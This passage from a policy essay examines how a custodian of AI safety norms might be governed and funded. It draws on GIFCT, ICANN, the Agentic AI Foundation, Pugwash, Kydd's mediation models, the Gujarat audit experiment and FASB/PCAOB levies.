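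GIFCT's founders gave it staff and legal independence but kept control of the board. According to GIFCT's *Governance*, Meta (formerly Facebook), Microsoft and YouTube hold board seats without standing for election, and the other members elect up to two more companies each year. Governments, international organisations and civil society groups sit on a separate advisory committee, which reports on priorities and past performance but cannot overrule the board. The board also reviews and updates the committee's membership, so board companies that the committee criticises have a say in who sits on it.

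As a founder, Twitter held a permanent seat on GIFCT's board, which became awkward after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and renamed it X. In September 2024, BusinessWorld's *Tech Industry Group Concerned Over Extremist Content on X* cited a Sunday Times report of turmoil inside GIFCT over X's place on the board. Researchers at the Community Security Trust, a British charity that combats antisemitism, had reportedly found propaganda from banned groups within ten minutes of searching the platform. Founding companies kept their seats even if their owners changed, and ordinary members voted only on the elected seats. X has since left the board, and GIFCT no longer lists it as a founding company.

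GIFCT has grown and become somewhat more open. It had 39 member companies in November 2025 and 44 a year later, and its members elected Discord and Twitch to the board for 2026. GIFCT (2026) announced another elected seat and a redesign of its advisory body. If this seat is in addition to those held by Discord and Twitch, the original companies will lose their majority and hold half the board. GIFCT also reported that it activated its incident response system a record number of times. This could mean that there were more attacks with an online element, or that GIFCT has become more ready to act on them.

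### The internet's naming functions

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a non-profit in California. It maintains the root zone, the master list of internet endings such as .com and .nz and of the servers responsible for each. Until 2016 it did this under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which also approved changes to the list. Many other governments disliked one country having that role.

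In March 2014 the department's telecommunications agency announced that it would transfer its oversight to the "global multistakeholder community", meaning the businesses, engineers, user groups and governments that take part in ICANN. The agency ruled out any plan that put governments in charge. ICANN submitted its proposals in March 2016, its board adopted new bylaws in May, and the contract expired on 1 October.

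Until late in the process, the US government could still delay the transfer. NetChoice (2016), a trade association of internet businesses, told Congress that the agency could extend the contract if necessary but had to decide by 15 August. This gave ICANN's directors a strong reason to accept limits on their own power, since ICANN might not become independent otherwise. Founders should settle a new body's safeguards before handing over control, because they have much less influence afterwards.

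ICANN lost its main outside check when its contract with the US government ended. As BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member* explains, the government had been able to decide whether to renew the contract. The designers wanted the community to have enforceable powers instead, but they could not put every internet user on a membership register. So they created the Empowered Community, an association under California law through which five groups within ICANN can act together. ICANN (2016) gave it the statutory power to appoint and remove directors.

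ICANN's *Annex 04* (2016) sets out seven powers for the community. The community can remove one director or recall the whole board. It can reject budgets, strategic plans and changes to ordinary bylaws, and the board needs its approval to change the "fundamental" bylaws. It can also start a binding independent review of the board's actions. The last power concerns the naming functions, which an ICANN affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers now performs. If the board wrongly rejects the findings of a review of these functions, the community can overrule the board and may begin a process to separate the affiliate from ICANN.

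That process is a kind of plan for failure that few founders make. The trademark for the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, the traditional name for these functions, went separately to a trust that holds property for internet engineers. If another organisation takes over the work, it can use the name.

The US government kept little formal control of the naming functions. It sits on ICANN's committee of governments and has a separate agreement with Verisign, the company that runs .com. But ICANN is still a California corporation subject to American courts, which matters to governments that distrust those courts.

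A practical weakness of ICANN's arrangement is that the Empowered Community cannot employ staff or own property, so groups with different interests must organise themselves before they can use its powers. They have approved changes to fundamental bylaws since 2016 but appear never to have recalled the board. This may be because the threat of recall keeps directors careful or because the procedure is too cumbersome to use, and the record so far fits both explanations.

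### The Agentic AI Foundation

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by using other software. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation to host agent tools. Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced three founding contributions. Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI systems to outside tools and data. Block, a payments company, gave an agent program called goose. OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a format for telling coding agents how to work on a particular project.

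This handover was quick, partly because the receiving organisation already existed. OpenAI's *Agentic AI Foundation* describes the new foundation as a directed fund under the Linux Foundation, so it did not need to set up its own legal and administrative systems. Many outsiders were also already working on MCP. A week after the launch, Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) counted 12,167 MCP contributors from 2,438 organisations.

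The founders kept influence through money and expertise. *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025) lists eight founding members that paid $350,000 each, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. In Linux Foundation projects, top-tier members normally get a seat on the governing board, which handles matters such as the budget. Each project's maintainers control its technical text. Anthropic gave up ownership of MCP, but its engineers remained among the maintainers. By early 2026 the foundation had announced 97 more members and a board chair, David Nalley of Amazon's cloud business.

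If the foundation neglected MCP, others could copy the text and continue the work, because MCP's licence is open. They would still have to persuade everyone else to adopt their version.

### Why a standard is easier to hand over than a safety norm

Companies follow a standard like MCP because it helps them sell their products. A database owner wants every AI agent to be able to use its database without having to write a separate connector for each developer. Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Block join new Linux Foundation effort*, reported that the new foundation was meant to stop agents splitting into incompatible, locked-down products. A developer that abandons the standard loses access to tools its customers want, so the custodian has little need to punish it. Engineers can also settle many disputes by checking whether two programs connect.

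A safety norm gives companies a reason to cheat, since a developer that skips outside tests may win customers while its rivals wait. The custodian has to look for such breaches and may have to rule against one of its own founders, so founders have a motive to keep a veto. Anthropic largely lacked that motive when it handed over MCP, because wider use of the protocol made Anthropic's products more useful, and competitors were more likely to trust the protocol once Anthropic no longer owned it.

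The contrast has exceptions. Companies fight hard over a technical standard when one of them expects to profit from owning it. A body that restrains companies can also be useful to them. GIFCT's database, for example, saves each platform from finding the same videos alone. An AI custodian could similarly share warnings about new ways of attacking models, which would give developers a reason to remain members. But a company that valued the warnings might still break a testing rule it found expensive.

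ICANN's safeguards are the most attractive model for an AI custodian, but they are weak evidence that AI developers would accept similar ones. Almost everyone who uses the internet loses if two lists of names compete, and the US government's approval of changes had become mostly a formality. A leading AI developer that let outsiders appoint and remove the directors of a testing body would give up control over when it could release its products.

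| | Christchurch Call | GIFCT | ICANN | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | Two governments to a charity, 2024 | Company project to a non-profit, announced 2019 | US government to ICANN's community, 2016 | Three companies to a Linux Foundation fund, 2025 |
| What passed | Support work, staff leadership, relationships | Joint project and shared tools | Oversight of naming functions | Ownership of three agent tools |
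| Control of the text or rules | Leaders from all sectors | Board | Board, with community approval for fundamental bylaws | Each project's maintainers |
| Choice of board | Not public | Permanent founder seats and yearly elections | Community appoints and can remove directors | Paying members have seats |
| What founders kept | Roles as leaders in the Call, with Ardern as patron | Three board seats | A place among other governments | Membership and technical roles |
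| Plan for failure | None announced | None announced | Community can seek to move the naming work | Anyone can copy the open text |
| Latest known state | Active, with an AI benchmark due in late 2026 | 44 members in November 2026 | Affiliate performs the naming functions | 97 more members by early 2026 |

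## What makes a custodian neutral?

GIFCT's founding companies kept permanent seats on its board, while ICANN gave its community the power to remove directors. Choices like these affect whether the parties to a norm will accept a ruling against them. People who want a "neutral" custodian often mean an impartial or independent one, but the Red Cross lists neutrality, impartiality and independence as separate principles.

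A custodian is neutral if it does not take sides and the parties believe that it does not. It is impartial if it applies the same standard to the same evidence, whichever party is involved. It is independent if it can decide against a party's wishes without losing money, staff, access or office.

A custodian can lose its neutrality without doing anything wrong. Suppose it checks whether five developers waited for outside tests and finds that only one did not. The finding is impartial, but that developer may claim that the custodian works for its rivals, and if the others believe it, the custodian is no longer neutral. Impartiality is also different from independence. A custodian that excuses every developer equally because they all pay its bills takes no side among them but is not independent, while a director with a job for life and a grudge against one developer is independent but not impartial.

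Founders can write much of a custodian's independence into its legal documents, and its staff can be careful to judge cases impartially. Neutrality is harder to secure because it depends partly on what other people believe about the custodian.

### Appointing and removing directors

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) considers how American law has protected agencies such as the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, from the president. The Federal Reserve's governors serve fourteen-year terms that end at different times. The president can remove them only "for cause", which roughly means for misconduct or neglect, not for disagreeing about policy. The bank also funds itself with interest from securities it owns, so it does not need a budget from Congress.

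With seven governors, one term ends every two years, so a president who serves four years can normally fill only two seats. In practice, governors often resign early, which gives presidents more appointments than intended. A custodian with staggered terms would have the same weakness if companies could hire its directors away.

Caputo contrasts these protections with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence that a new model may be dangerous. In October 2024, the chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and no rule protected members from dismissal. The board relied on this group for the information it needed to check the chief executive. Caputo proposed that the board ratify appointments, that members be protected from removal, and that OpenAI give the group dedicated funding that did not depend on the company's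 growth.

These proposals concern a team inside a company. A custodian outside the companies starts from a better position, but its founders can ask the same question: what could happen to a director in the month after voting against a large member?

Legal powers alone are not enough. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal power to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and the board could not run the company without them. Within days Altman had returned, and most of the directors who had voted against him had left. A custodian could lose a dispute in a similar way if most of its assessors hoped to work for the companies they assessed.

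### A board of twelve

Suppose a custodian's board has seven independent directors and five from firms. An ordinary decision needs seven votes, so the independents win if they all agree. If one of them sides with the firms, the vote is tied at six and the motion fails.

Suppose also that changing the rules needs two thirds of the board, or eight votes. The independents then need at least one firm to join them, and the five firms can block any change by voting together. With eight independents and four firms, the independents could change the rules alone. Founders could truthfully say that either board has an independent majority, so that description doesn't show whether the firms can block rule changes.

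| Decision | Votes needed | Who can carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | 7 of 12 | Seven independents, or five firms and two independents |
| Rule change | 8 of 12 | Seven independents and one firm, or five firms and three independents |
| Ruling on one firm, whose own director steps aside | 6 of 11 | Six independents, or four rival firms and two independents |
| Ruling on one firm, with all firm directors stepping aside | 4 of 7 | Four independents |

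The two-thirds rule also restrains the firms, which need three independents to weaken the text, so it mainly preserves whatever the founders first adopted. This is useful if the original text is strict. But founders often agree on something vague and promise to tighten it later, and the firms can then keep it vague. This problem is worse for AI safety rules because a test that was demanding when the board adopted it may be trivial for models released a year later.

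Five competitors will not always vote together. A company that is a year behind might welcome a limit that mainly slows the leader, and its vote would be enough for the independents to pass it. The firms are more likely to unite on matters that affect them all the same way, such as the cost of inspections or the power to expel a member.

Founders could require eight votes to weaken a rule but only seven to strengthen it. Directors would then argue about which changes count as weakening, so someone outside the board should decide. Founders also need to consider how the board replaces its independent directors. If appointing a new one takes eight votes, the firms can block any candidate, and once all seven independents have been replaced, every independent on the board will be someone the firms accepted.

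### Conflicts of interest

When the board rules on a single firm, that firm's director should not vote. But the other four firm directors work for competitors, which may gain if the ruling delays the firm's next model. With eleven directors left to vote, those four need only two independents to form a majority against the firm. The firm would then have good reason to doubt the verdict, even if it were correct. It is safer for all five firm directors to step aside and leave individual cases to the independents.

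Independent directors can have conflicts of interest too. They may own shares in a developer, advise one for a fee, or hope for a job at one. A custodian can forbid directors to hold such shares and make them wait a year or two before joining a company they have judged. But very strict rules about past employment would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, because they have worked for the companies that build them. It may be enough for former employees to disclose the connection and stay out of cases about their old employer.

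### Seat, confidentiality and published reasons

The country where an organisation is based determines whose courts can order it to hand over documents and whose government can freeze its accounts. The country where it meets controls who can get a visa to attend. This matters for a custodian with both American and Chinese members, since either government might want to see the other country's test results. The usual solution is to base the organisation in a neutral country, as the Red Cross did. The custodian can also meet in different countries, and it can send assessors to read the most sensitive data at the company that holds it, so that none of that data is kept in the custodian's own offices.

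Companies will not show a custodian their unreleased models unless it keeps what it learns confidential. But confidentiality makes it harder to check whether the custodian is fair, and it can shelter a company that has done something wrong. The Red Cross's silence in 1942 is an extreme example of confidentiality sheltering wrongdoers. A sensible compromise is to keep the evidence confidential but publish the ruling and the reasons for it.

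When a custodian publishes its reasons, a company can compare its treatment with a rival's. If the custodian accepted a two-week test from one developer and later rejected one from another, it would have to explain the difference. Publishing reasons also makes it harder for the custodian to change its interpretation quietly under pressure. But a competitor might learn something valuable from a detailed account of why a model failed, or an attacker might learn where to look. The custodian can leave out those details and still state which rule applied, how it read the rule and whether the company complied.

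### Which go-between will rivals believe?

These rules are of little use if the parties do not believe the custodian. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether a mediator must be neutral to be believed. One of them, Andrew Kydd, has published two mathematical models whose results at first seem contradictory.

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, considers a mediator who warns one side that the other will fight. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight without a settlement. Galtieri replied that Britain would not fight. Haig was telling the truth, but he sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to say so even if Britain were bluffing. In 1999, a Russian envoy persuaded Slobodan Milosevic of Serbia to accept NATO's terms,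 and Russian officials said they had warned him of a ground invasion. Kydd argues that Milosevic believed the Russians because they were on his side and would not have urged him to give way needlessly. Kydd acknowledges that another scholar disputes this account of Kosovo.

In the model, one side must decide how much to concede to a rival that may be willing to fight. The mediator has some evidence about the rival and can report it honestly or lie. Bigger concessions make war less likely, so a mediator who cares only about peace will always say that the rival is ready to fight. The side deciding what to concede knows this, so it ignores the warning.

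The temptation to lie is strong. Suppose the mediator's evidence suggests that the rival is weak. If the mediator reports this honestly and the listener believes it, the listener concedes less, and Kydd's equations give a 20% chance of war with the values he uses in his illustrations. If the mediator lies and is believed, the chance falls to about 3%.

A mediator who shares the listener's interests has a reason to be honest, since it does not want the listener to concede too much. With the same numerical values, and if war would harm both equally, the mediator is honest only if it cares about the disputed prize at least 78% as much as the listener does. Above about 138%, it starts to lie in the other direction, encouraging the listener to stand firm when the listener should give way.

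*The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), an early version of an article published the next year, is about mediation between two parties who mistrust each other. Both would gain from cooperating, but each fears that the other will cheat. The mediator knows something about each party's past behaviour and can tell the other whether to trust it.

Suppose two developers are deciding whether to wait for outside tests. Each gets 1 if both wait and 0 if neither does. A developer that waits while its rival cheats gets −2, and one that cheats while its rival waits gets 0.5. If the rival will wait with probability q, waiting is worth q − 2(1 − q) on average and cheating is worth 0.5q, so waiting is better only if q is above 0.8. A developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to wait will therefore not wait unless someone it believes can raise that estimate above 80%.

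In a simplified version of Kydd's model, the custodian gets a payoff of 1 if both developers wait, 0 if neither does, and β if a developer that trusted its word gets cheated. If q is the probability that the rival will wait, the custodian gains from vouching for the rival whenever q + β(1 − q) is above 0. A custodian that only wants the agreement to succeed has a β of 0, so it gains from vouching even when q is 0.1, and its word is worthless. If β is −4, it vouches only when q is above 0.8, which is the confidence the developer needs.

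A biased custodian also fails here. If it favours one company, it can honestly tell that company whether to trust its rival, but the rival cannot rely on what it hears in return. Kydd concludes that when the parties meet only once, the mediator must be "exploitation averse", meaning that it prefers no cooperation at all to seeing either side cheated.

The 2003 and 2005 models are more compatible than they look. A mediator who only wants peace, which is what Kydd means by "unbiased" in the 2003 model, fails in both. The 2003 model considers only mediators who favour one side or do not care how the dispute ends. It leaves out mediators who actively want a moderate outcome, and they are the ones who succeed in the 2005 model. The mediator also has a different task in each model, warning that a rival will fight in the 2003 model and giving assurance that a rival can be trusted in the 2005 model.

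When a custodian reports that a competitor has complied, it is giving an assurance, so the 2005 model fits better. The 2003 model would apply if the custodian told a leading developer that its rivals would leave unless the developer accepted a stricter rule. The developer might well suspect the custodian of exaggerating and prefer to hear this from someone on its own side.

The later model implies that a custodian has to be willing to say that a major developer has broken the rules, even if the arrangement might collapse as a result. A custodian that will not risk losing a member is close to the mediator who only wants agreement, and companies have little reason to believe its reports. This is uncomfortable for anyone running a custodian, because the head of a new body naturally wants to keep every large company in it, and funders may measure success by the number of members.

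A standing body can have a stronger incentive to be honest than a mediator hired for a single dispute. Kydd shows that the wish to keep a reputation for honesty can offset a limited amount of bias if the mediator expects more work and would lose that work after vouching for a cheat. His example is the private judges at medieval trade fairs, whom merchants could ask whether a possible trading partner had kept earlier contracts. By contrast, President Clinton, mediating between Israelis and Palestinians in 2000, had much to gain from one success and little prospect of similar work afterwards.

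Reputation works less well when cheating stays hidden, as it may if a developer skips tests on a model that it uses only internally. Concern for reputation can also make a custodian too cautious. In Kydd's repeated game, a mediator who never vouches for anyone can never lose its job for vouching wrongly. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues suggest in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies have another reason to be honest, because the press is more likely to expose their deception. If they are right, publishing its reasons should make a custodian more credible as well as fairer, since outsiders can check those reasons for contradictions.

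### Pugwash and its patron

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs earned trust on both sides of the Cold War. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto calling on scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before he died. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had left the project to build the first atomic bomb, did most of the organising.

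Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born steel and railway magnate, offered to pay for the conference if it was held at his lodge in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. According to Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, the organisers at first found this condition unacceptable, and they felt the same about an offer from the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, who wanted the conference in Monte Carlo. They planned to meet in New Delhi, but the Suez crisis disrupted travel, so they accepted Eaton's offer. British Pugwash (2025) records that 22 scientists from East and West attended in July 1957. Eric Burhop, a left-leaning Australian physicist, also took part, but the organisers left him out of the official count so that the meeting would look more moderate.

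Pugwash soon depended on Eaton for much more than money. He paid for the first two conferences by himself, and his assistant, Betty Royon, and her staff typed papers overnight, compiled the proceedings and sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists. In 1959 the scientists held a meeting in Austria without his office's help, and Rotblat thought it was less effective because it was poorly organised. They returned to Eaton's lodge that summer.

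Eaton did not try to decide what the scientists discussed, but his public statements affected how others saw them. He praised the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, compared the FBI to the Gestapo on American television, and often mentioned the conferences while making his own political arguments. In 1960 he received the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize. The Ford Foundation had refused to fund Pugwash, partly because it seemed too political. In September 1960 a news report quoted Eaton on the next meeting of "his" conference. The three American members of the organising committee publicly replied that scientists ran the conferences and that Eaton would attend only as a guest in future.

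The Soviet members thought their colleagues were exaggerating the problem. Sachse argues that American anti-communism shaped how the three Americans described it. The break with Eaton made Pugwash look more neutral in Washington, where many people saw him as a Soviet sympathiser, but in Moscow it could easily have looked like a concession to American opinion. The committee kept the name Pugwash. It chose Moscow for its next conference because every earlier one had been in the West.

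Independence from Eaton left Pugwash short of money. EA Forum's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* quotes Rotblat's remark that Pugwash "was run on a shoestring" for many years, and a reviewer's conclusion that it was nearly always at risk of insolvency.

Despite this, Pugwash continued its work on arms control. At its 1962 London conference, American and Soviet scientists proposed detecting underground nuclear tests with sealed, automatic instruments, which might have reduced the need for foreign inspectors. The idea entered the official negotiations, but the governments could not agree on inspections, and their 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests. Historians give Pugwash some credit for later agreements, including the limits on missile defences. Its exact influence is hard to establish because the discussions were private and governments had other sources of advice.

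Pugwash's standing rose over time. Mikhail Gorbachev and the West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt both acknowledged its usefulness. In 1995 Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts "to diminish the part played by nuclear arms ...", according to the citation reproduced in McMaster University's *Epilogue*. Pugwash still operates. British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?* gives its aim as the elimination of weapons of mass destruction, so its neutrality has only ever been between the governments that own those weapons and has not extended to the weapons themselves.

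Pugwash may have succeeded partly because each government could hear from its own scientists. Soviet committee members kept Khrushchev informed, and by 1961 some American participants were senior government advisers. In Kydd's later model, someone who favours you can honestly tell you whether to trust the other side. Pugwash had such people on both sides, so it did not need a single messenger whom everyone trusted. A custodian of AI safety norms could copy this by sending joint teams to inspect AI models, with each team including at least one assessor trusted by each group of members.

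However, Pugwash is only partial evidence for a custodian. It brought people together and developed proposals, but it never had to rule that the United States or the Soviet Union had broken an agreement. One such ruling might have made it unwelcome in Washington or Moscow.

### Does neutrality help the powerful?

Many campaigners distrust neutrality on principle. Elie Wiesel, an Auschwitz survivor, said in his 1986 Nobel Peace Prize acceptance speech that neutrality helps the oppressor and never the victim. In a dispute between a strong party and a weak one, treating both alike may leave the strong one in control. A neutral body may also stay quiet about abuses so that it can keep talking to the people responsible.

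Pugwash gives this objection some support. In 1959 Eaton wanted the scientists to endorse Khrushchev's call for universal disarmament. Eugene Rabinowitch, the leading American in the group, answered that they could bring all scientists together only through "self-restraint in public statements". He also thought the proposal unrealistic, so he was not suppressing his own opinion. But scientists who wanted to condemn the arms race more boldly could not do so in Pugwash's name, and the governments building the weapons escaped that criticism.

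One reply is that several organisations can divide the work. In 1971 a group of French doctors and journalists founded Médecins Sans Frontières, which treats patients and speaks publicly about what its staff see. Some of the founders had worked for the Red Cross in Nigeria's civil war. The Red Cross could continue its confidential visits while others spoke out. In AI, one body could inspect the models, another could keep the text of the norms and rule on breaches, and independent campaigners could criticise both the companies and the norms.

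If a separate body carried out inspections, the custodian would also find it easier to speak out, because it would have no access of its own to lose. The inspectors might then be tempted to stay silent, so they would need a duty to report every apparent breach to the custodian. Campaigners would also rely on these two bodies for evidence, because they usually cannot see inside an AI developer the way Médecins Sans Frontières doctors can see what happens in a clinic. If neither body published anything, campaigners would have little to say even though they were free to speak, and companies could cite their good standing as proof that the criticism was baseless.

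Separate bodies do less to reduce the advantage that neutral rules can give established companies. A large developer can afford months of outside testing more easily than a small one, even if the custodian applies the rule fairly to both. On the imaginary board of twelve, the five firms with seats would probably be the largest at the founding. A newcomer could ask for a sixth firm seat, but adding one would require a rule change, which the five existing firms could block. The founders could prevent this by including a rule in the original text that the firm seats rotate, before any company has a seat to defend.

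## Who can pay a custodian without controlling it?

A company with no seat on a custodian's board can still influence it by paying a large part of its budget. The company's influence depends on how quickly it can stop paying and on what information or decision-making power it gets in return. If one member's departure would force a custodian to dismiss half its staff, the directors will hesitate to rule against that member, even if their own posts are secure.

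| Source of money | Who can stop it | How soon | What the payer usually learns or decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | Nobody, if the gift is irrevocable | Never, though falling markets can shrink it | Donors set the terms and often choose the first trustees |
| Compulsory levy | The legislature, or the official who approves the budget | At the next yearly budget | Payers decide nothing, but the official sees the whole budget |
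| Matched public and industry funding | Either side | At the next yearly contribution | Both sides may comment on priorities |
| Member dues | Each member | At renewal, usually within a year | Members see the accounts and often elect directors |
| Project grants | Each funder | When the grant ends, often after one to three years | The funder chooses the subject and receives progress reports |
| Fees from those assessed | Each company assessed | Before its next assessment | The company often chooses its assessor and sees the findings early |

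Dues are the easiest money for a new body to raise, because its members already want it to exist. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, cites the Partnership on AI as a warning. Technology companies founded the Partnership and pay much of its budget. It has produced useful work, including a database of AI incidents, but Wallsten thinks any body whose income depends on the goodwill of the companies it studies will drift towards statements those companies can all accept.

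Project grants suit a custodian badly because much of its work is the same every year, and few funders want to keep paying for the same work. A custodian that depends on these grants will keep inventing new projects and may neglect the norm it is supposed to look after.

### When the assessed party pays the assessor

A company that pays its own assessor has the most direct influence over it, since it can hire a more lenient one next time. FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers, is funded largely by fees from the firms it oversees, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed industry funding for an AI standards body. The best evidence on whether such payments distort the results comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year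 experiment run there with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its dirtier plants to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year to take measurements. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

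The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant a random auditor, whom the plant could not choose or dismiss. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees whatever the report said. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on how accurate these back-checks showed the auditors to be. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

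Back-checks at plants under the old system showed that auditors underreported pollution. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles from their boilers, but the back-checks found that only 41% did. Auditors also seem to have invented figures that would not attract attention. Some 73% of their particle readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all the pollutants, auditors reported that nearly 85% of readings complied, when about 56% actually did.

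The new system cut false reports of compliance by roughly 80%, reducing that gap from 29 percentage points to about five. It did not end them, as 39% of the auditors' particle readings still lay just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. Better auditors replacing worse ones cannot explain the improvement, because 15 of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both systems at once, and the same firm tended to report higher pollution when the plant wasn't paying it.

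Plants in the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four economists' own research network, reports a 28% fall in both air and water pollution, but in the original article the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average difference also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. It shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

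Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom took strong action over lower levels of pollution, so the owners of cleaner plants had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was below one and a half times the limit. Honest reports on AI developers would likewise change little unless customers, insurers or governments acted on them.

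The experiment does not prove that paying assessors from a central pool is enough, because the researchers made the changes as a package. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a lenient auditor would win more business even if the money came from a pool. Back-checks alone would have the same problem, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the tests. There is some evidence for the accuracy bonus itself, because the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when it began, at the start of the second year. But all the auditors in the new system got the bonus at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison.

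During the experiment, research funds covered the pool, so the plants in the new system paid nothing. Gujarat later made the reform permanent. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development policy, the regulator approved changes to the scheme in 2012, and the revised scheme of January 2015 cited the study. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random and that plants again pay for audits, but at a fixed rate, so they can no longer choose whom to pay or bargain over the price. This arrangement is a more realistic model for AI than a pool funded by researchers, although the experiment did not test it.

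Some of this would transfer easily to AI. A custodian could set the fee for testing a model, choose the assessors and pay a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. The repeated tests would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where both teams measured the same chemicals with the same equipment. Two honest teams may disagree about whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because the result depends on how skilfully each team questions it. Random assignment would also work less well with five developers and perhaps six qualified assessors than with hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, because everyone would soon know everyone else.

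Duflo and colleagues also cite research comparing a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Frontier developers are few and rich, so an assessor would have a lot of business at stake with each.

### A levy and the people who approve it

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) is a private organisation that writes the rules American companies follow when reporting their profits. Until 2002 it relied on voluntary contributions from companies and accounting firms, along with sales of its publications, before moving to compulsory payments. Donors may expect something in return for voluntary contributions. In 2001 the energy company Enron considered giving $500,000 to FASB's new international counterpart, and Enron's chief accounting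 officer wanted to know whether the money would bring access to the people making the rules.

Enron collapsed that December after hiding large debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 109 replaced the gifts to FASB with an annual "accounting support fee". Each company with publicly traded securities must pay a share of it based on its market value, and opposing a new standard doesn't change the amount owed.

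FASB had more success against its critics after the change, though the levy may be only part of the reason. In 1993 it proposed that companies count employee stock options as an expense, which would have cut many technology companies' reported profits. Companies lobbied fiercely, the Senate voted 88 to 9 against the idea, and FASB settled for requiring disclosure. In 2004 it required companies to count the options as an expense, even though the House of Representatives had voted to block most of the requirement. By then the accounting scandals had weakened the opposition, and the international body had adopted a similar rule. The levy also doesn't restrain Congress, which created it and was the source of much of the pressure in the 1990s.

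CFO Dive reported that FASB's levy for 2026 was 11% below the previous year's $32.8 million, which makes it about $29 million. That covers only a little over half of FASB's $55.3 million budget. FASB also earns money from publications and can draw on reserves.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, reviews the fee every year. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps FASB Accounting Fees Steady for 2026* (2026) reports that the SEC found that year's fee fair and reasonable. The SEC was much tougher on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and is funded by a levy under the same section. In January 2026 the SEC approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, a cut of 9.4%. According to Accounting Today's *SEC OKs slimmer budget and salaries for PCAOB*, the SEC also cut board members' pay by 42% and the chair's by 52%.

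SEC chairman Atkins (2026) defended the cuts in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, calling the budget a first step in "refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission". King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes him describing the budget as a significant part of the SEC's oversight and comparing the fee to a tax. He has a point, since a private body that can make thousands of companies pay for it should have to justify its spending, and the PCAOB's salaries had been very high. But an official who can halve the chair's pay while redefining the mission has more influence over the PCAOB than any single company that pays the fee.

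Even general cuts in government spending can reach a levy paid by companies, so the founders of a levy-funded body should not assume that private money is safe from public budget rules. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* explains that the White House budget office applied an automatic 5.7% cut, or $20.6 million, to the PCAOB, although companies pay the fee that funds it. The effect was small because the PCAOB could use the $22.8 million held back in 2025.

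A true levy requires a law, and therefore a government. This is a serious problem for a custodian with both American and Chinese members, because whichever government collected the money could also reduce it. The members could come close to a levy by contract. Each developer might promise to keep paying for three years after giving notice, so that it could not punish a ruling by leaving. A court would have to be willing to enforce that promise. Each payer would also still matter far more than in accounting, where FASB's $29 million comes from thousands of companies, none of which it needs to please. If five developers shared a $50 million budget equally, each would pay $10 million.

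### Money from opposing sides

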